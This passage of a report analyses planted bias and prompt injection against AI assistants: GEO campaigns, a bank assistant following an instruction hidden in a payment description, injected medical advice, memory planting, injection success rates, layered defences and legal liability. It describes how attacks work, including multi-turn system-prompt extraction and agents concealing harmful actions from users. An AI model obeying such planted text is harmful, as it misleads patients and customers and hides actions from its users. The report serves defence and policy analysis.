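Rivals can also attack a company's reputation. Caixin Global reports that some GEO clients pay to plant damaging information about competitors, though it identifies no company that was harmed. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* (2026) describes two people in Shanghai who used AI tools to write false articles about carmakers including Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo, and published 700,000 posts through thousands of social media accounts. Police arrested them, and prosecutors charged them with illegal business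 operations. The entry says the posts caused reputational and economic harm, but it does not say that any chatbot repeated them. A chatbot that searches social media might repeat such claims, and a carmaker that monitored only the posts would not see its answers.

Professional firms face a similar problem. Chen and Zhu give the example of a law firm that promotes itself with invented rankings and case numbers. People who choose the firm on a chatbot's recommendation may overpay or assert their rights late, and more honest firms lose business.

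### Attacks compared with ordinary errors

There is good reason to think planted bias is still a small problem. Three of the six cases are laboratory experiments, one is a television demonstration and one is an authorised test. The remaining case, Microsoft's, is a count of attempts, with no evidence that they worked. No case documents a deployer losing money.

Attempts on the open web also fail more often than the well-known demonstrations suggest. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but the researchers had little success with most of the other topics they tried. An invented concept is probably an easy case because no other website discusses it, as was true of the Apollo-9. A supplier that wants to displace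 a well-known rival has to compete with everything already published about that rival. A citation is also weaker than a recommendation, since a tool may cite a page without endorsing it.

The sellers' own evidence is unreliable. Wang explains that a GEO firm typically asks chatbots about a brand before and after a campaign, and treats the job as done if the brand has begun to appear in the answers. Chatbots' answers vary, so the brand might have appeared without the campaign. Chen and Zhu argue against inferring an effect from a single answer. They recommend repeating the tests at different times and recording what the firm published and when.

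Official-looking databases can also make the problem seem better documented than it is. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, another AI-generated entry, classifies data poisoning in China as an incident that has caused or is causing harm, but it doesn't identify a victim or give a monetary figure.

Ordinary model error may well do more harm than attacks. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the models gave 4 unsafe answers in 108 conversations without the attack and 98 more with it. An attacker would therefore have to reach about 4% of all conversations (4 ÷ 98) to cause as many unsafe answers as the models' own errors. The paper's breakdown by category suggests that the models gave only 1 unsafe answer without the attack, which would lower that share to about 1%. In the experiment with cancer images, GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without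 an attack and 89% with one, so an attacker would have to alter about a third of the images to cause as many misses as the model's own errors. A hospital that expects few attacks would probably prevent more harm by choosing a more accurate model than by defending against attacks.

This comparison counts errors without measuring the harm each one does. A model's ordinary errors fall on important and trivial questions alike, but an attacker can choose the most valuable target, such as a financial controller who approves large invoices, and the most harmful advice. An ordinary error is also unlikely to send a bank customer to a criminal's login page, so a bank can't treat phishing through its assistant as a small addition to the mistakes the assistant already makes.

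Organisations also notice some losses much more easily than others. A customer whose account is empty will call the bank, but a hospital that bought the second-best pump is unlikely to report a loss, because the pump works and the hospital has sensible reasons on file for choosing it.

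## What defences catch and what they miss

An organisation can act against planted bias at several points, from the model's training data to the person who acts on its answer. The table shows which defences would probably have stopped the planted answer in each of the six main cases. These judgements are based on how the attacks worked, because no one has tested every defence on every case. "Partly" means the defence would have stopped some versions of the attack or made it easier to notice.

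| Defence | False vaccine articles | Injected medical advice | Apollo-9 wristband | Slanted documents | Notes in memory | Bank assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of origin | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Screening incoming text | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Ranking instructions by source | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Limits on reading and acting | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
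| Checks on answers | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Human approval | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |

### Records of where data and models came from

Goh and colleagues want developers to document the sources of every training set, how they selected the text and which quality filters they applied. For a model fine-tuned on patient notes, the record would name the hospital systems and the period the notes came from. The hospital's IT security staff would verify it before deployment. Goh and colleagues compare this documentation to the requirement that drug manufacturers disclose where their ingredients come from.

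The comparison is limited because a laboratory can test an ingredient for contamination, whereas an accurate source record would only trace the false vaccine articles to a huge web crawl. Records are more useful for a document store, where they could show a hospital's buyer that a pump's manufacturer wrote most of the files about it. But they help only if someone uses them. bunq could see which account had sent the €0.02, but its assistant still followed the text in the payment's description.

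Staff can compare a downloaded model file with the developer's original and test it for known kinds of backdoor. The comparison would reveal a copy that someone had altered before uploading it, but not a model that the developer had unknowingly trained on poisoned text.

Goh and colleagues also recommend testing models on realistic, multi-step clinical cases, because they expect a poisoned model's faulty logic to show up there more than in exam questions. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment in which such a test exposed a poisoned model. The test would also need to be large. Suppose a clean model gives harmful answers about vaccines 10% of the time and a poisoned one 14.8%, which is probably the rise Alber's team found. Testers would have to grade more than 700 answers about vaccines from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital has no clean copy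 to compare with and doesn't know to test answers about vaccines.

### Screening text before the model reads it

A filter can inspect messages, documents and payment descriptions and block those that look like attacks. It works best when the planted text has a recognisable form. The "Summarize with AI" links are good candidates for filtering because few readers have a reason to send an assistant a prefilled instruction to trust a particular company. The payment description that got past bunq's filters had no recognisable form.

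A filter that looks for instructions won't catch the Apollo-9 articles or a slanted product file, because neither contains any. In the medical experiment, much of the injected text looked like clinical reasoning, which a hospital can't block without also blocking real patients.

*AI Insights*, the UK government guidance, warns that attackers may hide instructions in images attached to emails, hoping that image-processing software has weaker protection. It also advises against defences that depend on a secret, such as where the user's text sits among the system's instructions. An experiment cited by Goh and colleagues supports this advice. Across ten models, a conversation over several turns raised the average success rate of attempts to extract the system prompt from 17.7% to 86.2%.

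### Training models to rank their sources

Training a model to rank instructions by source applies directly to only one of the six cases, the bank assistant, which obeyed an instruction in material it had fetched for the customer. In the medical experiment and the memory case, the planted text arrived in the user's own message. The other three cases involved false or one-sided claims rather than instructions.

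This matters for reading the robustness figures in system cards, the reports AI companies publish on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 measures robustness by the share of attacks in which the model obeys planted text. The company tested this in four settings: coding, using software tools, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing the web. It tested the product as the public gets it, so when a safety filter blocked a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead.

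| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Very strong attacks, by the security firm Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, without added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injection | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
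| Claude Opus 5 | Same benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Average over attacks | 3.77% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, which also reports that safeguards lowered the 78.6% to 57.1%. The Decoder also reported the three results on Gray Swan's benchmark, from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the OpenAI figure, from an August update. By contrast, attacks in which the user tried to override the operator's instructions succeeded only about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained another model to generate those attacks.

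The table can't show which company's models are safer, because the companies used different attacks, simulated tasks and measures. Opus 5's 2.0% is the rate at which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded, which would mean about 0.13% per attempt if the attempts were independent. OpenAI's 3.77% is an average over single attacks. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

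Anthropic's models have continued to improve on these tests. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1, released in September, as its most robust model yet on the outside benchmark of indirect injection. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but warned that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer than every model in the table. A company that uses one of them needs figures for that model, because safeguards rarely carry over completely between versions or vendors, as *AI Insights* notes.

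Such figures can be hard to find or compare. VentureBeat reviewed what the companies had disclosed by June 2026 and found that Anthropic showed how attackers' success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

A public competition provides evidence from outside the companies' own laboratories, although the paper reporting it (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) was written partly by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes. According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in three weeks, for prizes totalling US$40,000. About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The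 average participant made almost 600 attempts and could learn from earlier failures, and defences generally do worse against attackers who adapt.

In the competition, an attempt counted as a success only if the model carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. This is different from planted bias, where the harm may be a one-sided comparison of two pumps, and a model that does well on one can do badly on the other. In the experiment by Zhou's team, GPT-5.4 abandoned 36.1% of its correct medical answers after reading one false sentence, a far higher rate than any current injection score in the table.

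According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, the model is the company's most resistant to injection on the outside benchmark, but it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Planted text often contains such claims, as when a fake guideline names a reputable source.

### Repeated attempts

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

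1 − 0.99^100 = 1 − 0.366 = 63.4%.

After ten attempts the chance is about 10%, and after 500 it is over 99%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. By the same formula, that would give 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others, so further attempts on the hard ones mostly failed. The formula therefore tends to overstate the danger when the attacker only repeats similar attacks, though it can understate the danger when the attacker learns from each failure.

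An attacker can also try once on each of many people. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the attack has a 1% chance of working on each inbox, ten assistants would follow the hidden instruction on average. If all the assistants run on the same model, though, the email will probably work on either many of them or almost none.

Goh and colleagues recommend limiting how many requests each user can make. This slows down someone who attacks a chatbot by typing into it, but it does little against someone who attacks through an email or a payment, because that person never logs in to the assistant.

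How much a low success rate matters also depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who needs one customer's password can profit from a 1% success rate, but a boiler manufacturer gains almost nothing from appearing in an extra 1% of chatbot answers.

### Whether anyone can prevent it completely

David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. It advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to reconsider using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. A 2025 report on attacks against AI from NIST, the US standards institute, similarly treats existing defences as partial and suggests that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text.

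According to The Decoder, OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025. In October 2026, five specialists at a French cybersecurity conference told Boero that even the best models could not yet fend off these attacks (*Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, 2026).

The strongest recent evidence that defences work is that Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. That is a great improvement, but zero failures in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in scenarios of the same kind. The result also doesn't rule out new kinds of attack. Passing more tests cannot provide the guarantee the official bodies are asking for, which is one like parameterised queries provide for databases.

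Many engineers reply that they don't need a guarantee that the model can't be fooled. They accept that an outsider will sometimes fool it and design the rest of the system so that a fooled model can do little damage. David C and NIST both recommend versions of this approach, so there is less disagreement than the headlines suggest.

### Limits on what an assistant can read and do

The simplest limit is to withhold text that the assistant doesn't need. A bank's assistant can add up a customer's grocery spending from amounts and merchant categories without seeing what strangers wrote in the description field. Turning off memory prevents a note planted by a company from affecting later conversations. A hospital can let its assistant search only documents that a pharmacist has approved, which would keep out anything like the Apollo-9 articles.

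When the assistant must use an outsider's text, a designer can divide the work between two models. For the question about groceries, the steps would be:

1. One model reads only the customer's question and decides which records to fetch.
2. A second model, which can't send messages or move money, reads the payment descriptions and labels each one with a category from a fixed list, such as "groceries" or "rent".
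3. Ordinary software adds up the amounts in the chosen category and shows the customer the total.

An instruction in a description could make the second model choose the wrong category, which would make the total wrong. It could not put a phishing message on the customer's screen, because "log in again here" is not one of the categories. The software enforces this limit even if the second model follows every instruction in the descriptions. However, the assistant can no longer answer open questions about the descriptions, such as what a friend wrote with a payment.

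How often attacks succeed also seems to depend heavily on the system around the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even without safeguards. When the same model could read and operate a whole computer screen, it followed an injected instruction on the first attempt 17.8% of the time.

Limits on actions are much less useful against planted bias than against theft. In all six cases, the assistant caused harm through an answer that a person read, and no permission system stops a shopping assistant from recommending a wristband. Even if a company removed an assistant's access to email, payments and every database, a slanted file would still lead the assistant to give the company's buyer a slanted comparison. Splitting the work between two models doesn't help either, because a summary of a one-sided document is one-sided whichever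 model writes it. A designer can replace free text with fixed categories in a spending report, but not in medical advice or a comparison of suppliers, where the customer is paying for the text itself.

### Checks on the finished answer

Software can also inspect an answer before anyone reads it. A bank can block links to outside websites, a measure that bunq and Blue41 discussed, though a false message without a link would still get through. A shopping assistant could refuse to recommend a product that no known retailer sells, a rule that would have excluded the Apollo-9.

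Checking medical answers against a knowledge graph catches many false claims but also raises many false alarms. Fixed rules about drugs are narrower and more reliable. In Lee's experiment on medical advice, the attack produced 102 unsafe recommendations. Rules against recommending thalidomide or methotrexate in pregnancy, or meperidine with the patient's antidepressant, would have blocked 24 of them. Sending every oxycodone recommendation to a clinician would have caught another 33. The other 45 recommended red ginseng, a legal product that few hospitals would have thought to write a rule about.

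None of these checks would catch an answer that misleads only by omission. If somebody later suspects a problem, tracing the answer to its source passages can help.

### A layered workflow for hospitals

Since every defence misses something, Goh and colleagues propose combining them in a sequence of checks. Their October 2026 article is a Viewpoint and does not measure how well the checks work. They say hospitals still need to validate the sequence in practice.

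Before deployment, a model must pass a check on where its data came from, then a check on the integrity of the model itself. If a model fails, hospital staff should hold it back and escalate the failure for investigation, because a model that fails after passing earlier checks may have been the target of a sophisticated attack. The hospital starts with a narrowly defined use and reviews what data the assistant can see, what it can do and how it might fail.

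Once the assistant is in service, each request goes through four layers:

1. The system confirms who the user is and limits how often they can send requests.
2. A filter looks for known attack patterns in the request and in outside material, such as imported notes and web pages.
3. If the model wants to use a tool, the system checks that the hospital has permitted that action.
4. If the action could have serious consequences, such as changing a patient's record or making a referral, a clinician must approve it.

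A last filter then removes harmful or confidential content. The article makes developers responsible for building the filters, IT staff for managing access and logs, a clinical governance committee for deciding what the assistant may be used for, and clinicians for approving actions that affect individual patients.

The workflow would be good at stopping an injected order to change a patient's medication. It would be less effective against the altered discharge letters in the experiment by Hauke's team, where the model left out a kidney cancer. The clinician who requests the summary is a legitimate user, so the request passes the first layer. The filter might miss hidden text that doesn't match a known pattern. The model calls no tool and changes no record, so the third and fourth layers don't apply. The summary is polite and reassuring, with nothing in it for the last filter to flag as harmful.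 The clinician then receives it as an ordinary answer and isn't asked to approve anything.

Goh and colleagues want the layers to be independent, so that the failure of one doesn't compromise the rest. If three independent layers each missed 20% of attacks, only 0.8% would get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But text that looks like an ordinary clinical note may get past a filter and a tired reader for the same reason. If all three missed the same attacks, 20% would still get through.

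### The clinician as the last check

Goh and colleagues call human approval the final and most critical layer. In their example, an assistant drafts discharge instructions and prepares changes to a patient's drugs, and a clinician approves the changes before they enter the medication list. A check is sensible here because the clinician sees a specific drug and dose, knows what both are for, and can compare them with the chart.

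The difficulty with asking people for approval is that they grant it so often. Penligent, a security company, relays Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, which Anthropic connects with approval fatigue. This rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may deserve approval. It also doesn't measure how many bad requests people approve, which is what matters. Doctors approving a prescription may also behave differently from programmers approving a command.

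Still, careful review may be impractical in a hospital. Suppose a clinician reviews 50 drafts a day and an outsider has tampered with one in 1,000. The clinician would see a tampered draft about once every 20 working days. If checking a draft properly against the original letter takes three minutes, 50 drafts take two and a half hours, which may be more time than the assistant saves. Managers who bought the assistant to shorten the working day will probably not allow that much time for checking. The evidence on over-reliance also suggests that clinicians may not realise how much the draft has influenced them.

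Attackers also choose what the reviewer sees. The competition counted an attack only if the model concealed it from the user, and 8,648 attempts qualified. A reviewer who saw only the assistant's account of its work would have had little reason to object to any of them. A clinician's approval screen should therefore show the proposed change next to the passage in the original letter, taken directly from the file rather than retold by the model.

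A busy clinician can probably serve as the last check on a few specific, visible decisions, such as new prescriptions, but is a poor last check on every summary, because finding an omission means reading the document the summary was supposed to replace. A hospital can test its own staff by adding a few known errors to drafts in a supervised exercise. If clinicians caught 18 of 20 wrong drugs but only 3 of 20 missing diagnoses, the hospital would know that their approval was a useful safeguard for prescriptions but not for summaries.

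## Legal duties and responsibility when an outsider plants the bias

No set of defences stops every attack, so some patients will act on planted advice. Courts and regulators will then have to decide who is responsible for the harm. Few of the laws they would apply were written for language models. A hypothetical case shows where those laws fit and where they don't.

A hospital's website has an assistant that answers patients' questions from a collection of leaflets. A company that sells an online anxiety course writes a leaflet that looks like clinical guidance, and the hospital's software collects it from a shared feed of patient information. According to the leaflet, chest tightness in women under 60 is usually stress and can wait for a routine appointment. For six weeks the assistant tells men with chest tightness to go to the emergency department but tells many women to try relaxation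 exercises and phone their family doctor. One of these women is having a heart attack, and the delay leaves her with permanent heart damage.

The hospital is the deployer, the software vendor is the provider, and the anxiety company is the outsider.

### Whether the assistant is high-risk

The heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A hospital assistant can qualify as high-risk because of how it is used or because it is a regulated product.

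Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include triage of emergency patients. *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains how the European Commission proposes to apply the list. Under the draft, a tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. A chatbot that judges how urgent a mental health crisis is could also qualify, but software for managing appointments does not. Classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, which regulators would infer from its marketing as well as its instructions. A vendor that advertises its assistant as a place to ask about symptoms would struggle to argue later that it is only an appointment tool.

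For products, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a system to be high-risk. The system must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device of class IIa or above. The law firm Hogan Lovells reproduces a table from official guidance in which every device of class IIa, IIb or III is high-risk and most class I devices are not.

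The assistant in the example probably qualifies by at least one route, because it tells people whether to go to the emergency department. The vendor might argue that the leaflet was at fault and the software worked as designed, but the Commission's draft gives some support to the opposite view. Under its discussion of safety components, incorrect outputs can count as a malfunction, and outside influences can cause one, although the example given is an unexpected data format, not an attack. The discussion excludes purely financial loss, so this reasoning would not help a bank customer who lost money to a planted message.

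### Duties that have not started

Neither the vendor nor the hospital has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that falls into both categories would presumably face the earlier date.

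One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. Vendors therefore don't yet have an agreed European standard for how well an assistant should resist planted text.

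Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment mostly provided more time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The industry association MedTech Europe wanted device makers to meet the AI requirements through the medical device laws alone. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it complains that makers of industrial machinery got such an exemption and device makers did not. The complaint has some merit, since the 2017 device law already requires manufacturers to consider information security. But that law was written before hospitals had assistants that answer from whatever documents they find.

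Under the European Union's amendment, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. In 2031, a public hospital and a private one could therefore run the same assistant, with the rules applying only to the public hospital's system. Vendors often replace the models behind their assistants, so the exemption may not last long in practice, but it isn't clear whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

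### How well the main articles fit a planted leaflet

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty | Does it cover the leaflet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Vendor | Use training, validation and testing data of good quality | No, unless the vendor trains or tests the model on it |
| 15 | Vendor | Make the system accurate and resistant to errors and attacks | Probably |
| 26 | Hospital | Check the input data it controls, monitor the system and stop using it if it is dangerous | Yes, if the hospital controls the collection |
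| 73 | Vendor | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Yes, if there is a probable link to serious harm |

Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, but only in data used to develop the system. It would apply to the false vaccine articles that Alber's team planted in training data. A vendor whose training data had no such biases could comply fully with Article 10 even if its assistant regularly repeated the anxiety company's leaflet.

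Article 15 is broader. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. The listed attacks include data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. A planted leaflet fits the last of these best. The vendor could object that the anxiety company had permission to post in the shared feed, and that the assistant is meant to find and repeat relevant leaflets. But the vendor owes some protection even if the leaflet was not an attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's outputs can change for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons, and another paragraph of Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to ordinary errors in their surroundings.

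The hospital has the duty that fits the leaflet most closely. Article 26, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a deployer to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce its output, and a retrieved leaflet fits that definition well. The hospital chose the feed, so it would have to show some reason for trusting it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous must also suspend its use and inform the vendor and the regulator without undue delay. If a nurse noticed the difference between men and women in the second week, the hospital would have to act then rather than wait for the next software update.

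Article 73 gives the vendor up to 15 days to report a serious incident after it or the hospital learns of it, or 10 days if someone has died. For medical devices, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, only breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights are reported under this article. If the assistant is a device, the vendor would report the woman's heart damage under the device laws and the unequal treatment of women under the AI Act. During its investigation, the vendor must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Whoever removes the leaflet should therefore keep a copy and the record of which answers drew on it. Incident reporting will start with the other high-risk duties in December 2027 and August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, although the *Article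 73* page still lists August 2026.

The hospital may need information from the vendor to do any of this. If the hospital turned a general-purpose chatbot into a triage tool, it would become the provider and take on the vendor's duties. The European Union's amended Article 25 then requires the original vendor to supply technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But the vendor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, so one sentence in the contract could leave the hospital with all the duties and no technical help.

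### European law that already applies

Some duties are already in force. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the amendment did not postpone the transparency duty for systems that interact directly with people. Patients must be able to tell that they are talking to an AI, but nobody has to tell them which documents it uses to answer.

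The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase errors without delay. The leaflet isn't personal data because it describes women in general. The assistant's reply to one patient arguably is personal data, particularly if the hospital saves "probable stress" in her record. The accuracy principle would then require the hospital to correct her record, but it wouldn't apply to the leaflet that caused the error.

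To find out whether women got worse advice, the hospital would have to analyse conversations full of health data, which the GDPR strictly protects. The European Union's amendment makes this easier by giving deployers a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, provided this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this legal basis.

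NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services, fits the leaflet case better than the GDPR. It covers medium-sized and large healthcare providers, and its definition of an incident includes events that compromise the authenticity or integrity of any stored data, personal or not. If the incident could cause considerable harm, the hospital must send the national authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

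A new EU directive on product liability will matter most to the injured woman. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including software that runs as an online service. If the assistant was defective and the defect helped cause her injury, the vendor must compensate her even if it was not negligent, and its liability to her does not shrink because a third party, here the anxiety company, also contributed. She would still have to prove the defect, but courts can order the vendor to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses.

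### The same case in the United States

No US federal law corresponds to the AI Act, so the case would fall under several older health laws.

The HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals, and vendors that handle patient data for them, to protect the integrity of electronic health information, which means preventing anyone from altering or destroying it without authority. They must also guard against threats they can reasonably anticipate. But the rule protects only information about identifiable patients, and the leaflet contains none. A false line planted in a discharge letter would alter protected information, so two attacks that produce the same bad advice can have different legal consequences. The hospital still can't ignore the leaflet, because the rule also requires it to respond to security incidents, including interference with the operation of an information system. In January 2025,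 the US health department proposed a stricter version that would remove much of hospitals' flexibility in choosing safeguards. The current integrity duties stand unless a final rule replaces them.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act addresses the harm more directly, by prohibiting discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Since 1 May 2025 hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity, but that ruling would not affect a case about worse advice to women.

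The hospital could argue that the assistant does not support clinical decisions, since no clinician is involved. It could also argue that it had no reason to examine the assistant, because the software has no setting for sex and the patient mentioned hers in a message. The second argument might excuse a failure to look for the problem, but it would be weak once the hospital knew that women were getting worse advice, since the general ban does not depend on how the software is built.

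The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly regulates the vendor. Congress exempted some decision support software from device regulation, but only for software used by health professionals, so a patient-facing tool that assesses chest pain may well be a device. Since March 2023, makers of internet-connected devices have had to include a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses when they apply to sell a new one. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning as a threat that makers should address, though guidance is not legally binding. The hospital must itself report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, normally within ten working days.

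### Firms that disowned their chatbots

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in February 2024 and awarded him about C$812. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

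*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims decision that binds no other court, and it involved a chatbot nobody had tampered with. Its reasoning, if followed, would stop a hospital from blaming its assistant as if it worked for someone else. But the decision doesn't settle what happens when an outsider deceives a careful hospital, because the tribunal applied a standard of reasonable care, which such a hospital may have met.

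Later rulings on false AI answers have gone both ways. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false statement about how a campaign group was funded. In a case reported in January 2026, a Hangzhou court rejected a claim against a company whose chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university, partly because the company had taken reasonable precautions. Vendors can also be sued directly in some discrimination cases. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a California federal court let a job applicant's suit against a maker of hiring software proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. None of these cases involved planted text.

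### What the outsider owes

The anxiety company has behaved worst, and consumer law already prohibits much of what it did. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices bans traders from posing as consumers, hiding their commercial purpose, or commissioning fake reviews. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive marketing, and its 2024 rule on fake reviews covers those written by AI.

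True statements can also break these laws. The EU directive prohibits leaving out information that a consumer needs for a decision, so a leaflet with six accurate sentences about stress and none about heart attacks could be unlawful. The same reasoning might apply to the summary buttons that Microsoft found, whose labels did not mention the hidden request to remember the company. A regulator would have to show that this request was likely to change what consumers buy, and there is little evidence of that so far. Most of these protections do not cover a hospital's purchasing department, because they were written for consumers. The EU has a separate, more limited law on misleading advertising to businesses.

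China had no specific regulations on generative engine optimisation (GEO) when state television exposed the Apollo-9 wristband in March 2026. Cheng reports that the market regulator had recently made AI-generated content one of its priorities for digital advertising. Li Fumin, a researcher at Shandong University of Finance and Economics, told her that such campaigns amount to false advertising and unfair competition, and violate consumers' rights by showing them marketing they can't recognise. Song Xiangqing, of the Commerce Economy Association of China, wanted a new law against deliberately polluting AI data sources and a white list of trusted ones. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China*, another of its AI-generated entries, says regulatory responses are under way but names no measure or penalty.

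A new law may be less necessary because China's unfair-competition law already prohibits false publicity and fake reviews. A firm that made up a wristband to make money could be punished under it. The boiler manufacturer is a harder case because the articles its vendor posted from thousands of accounts may have been accurate. A white list would exclude those articles, but it would also exclude a small manufacturer with a good product that the listed sources hadn't covered.

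Whatever the law provides, the injured woman may get nothing from the outsider, because it might be anonymous, abroad or bankrupt. She would then have to seek compensation from the hospital and the vendor.

### Whether the attack excuses the hospital

The hospital can fairly say it is a victim too. It did not write the leaflet, gained nothing from it, and bought an assistant that worked well in testing. Official guidance warns against expecting complete protection. If hospitals must pay for every attack, cautious ones will withdraw their assistants, and a patient whom the assistant would have told at 3 a.m. to call an ambulance may find no help.

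But given the same official warnings, the hospital knew, or should have known, that outsiders plant text. It chose to let the assistant answer from a feed that strangers could add to. The patients could not see the feed, and had good reason to trust a page with the hospital's name on it.

Foreseeability seems to me too blunt a test on its own, since almost any attack is foreseeable in general terms.

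The hospital's responsibility depends more on which precautions it skipped and how much work they would have taken. If the feed adds 20 leaflets a month and a nurse needs 15 minutes to check who wrote each one and whether it agrees with accepted guidance, the check takes five hours a month, so a hospital that skipped it has a weak excuse. The excuse would be much stronger if a criminal had used a stolen password to alter a leaflet that the nurse had already approved.

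Compensation is a separate matter from blame. Even if the hospital did everything it could, the woman has permanent heart damage and did nothing wrong. The hospital and the vendor can insure themselves, spread the cost over many customers and try to recover it from the anxiety company. She can do none of these things. This favours compensating her without requiring proof that somebody was careless, which is how the new EU directive treats defective products. The cost could still lead small hospitals to stop offering such a service, which is a reason to place more of it on the vendor, who sells to many hospitals and can fix the fault for all of them.

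### Whether to tell the patients

Suppose 400 women received the bad advice and 1% of them have a serious undiagnosed heart problem. A message from the hospital could still help those four women. The women also told the hospital about their symptoms in confidence, and it would be odd for the hospital to correct its leaflets but leave the women believing the old answer.

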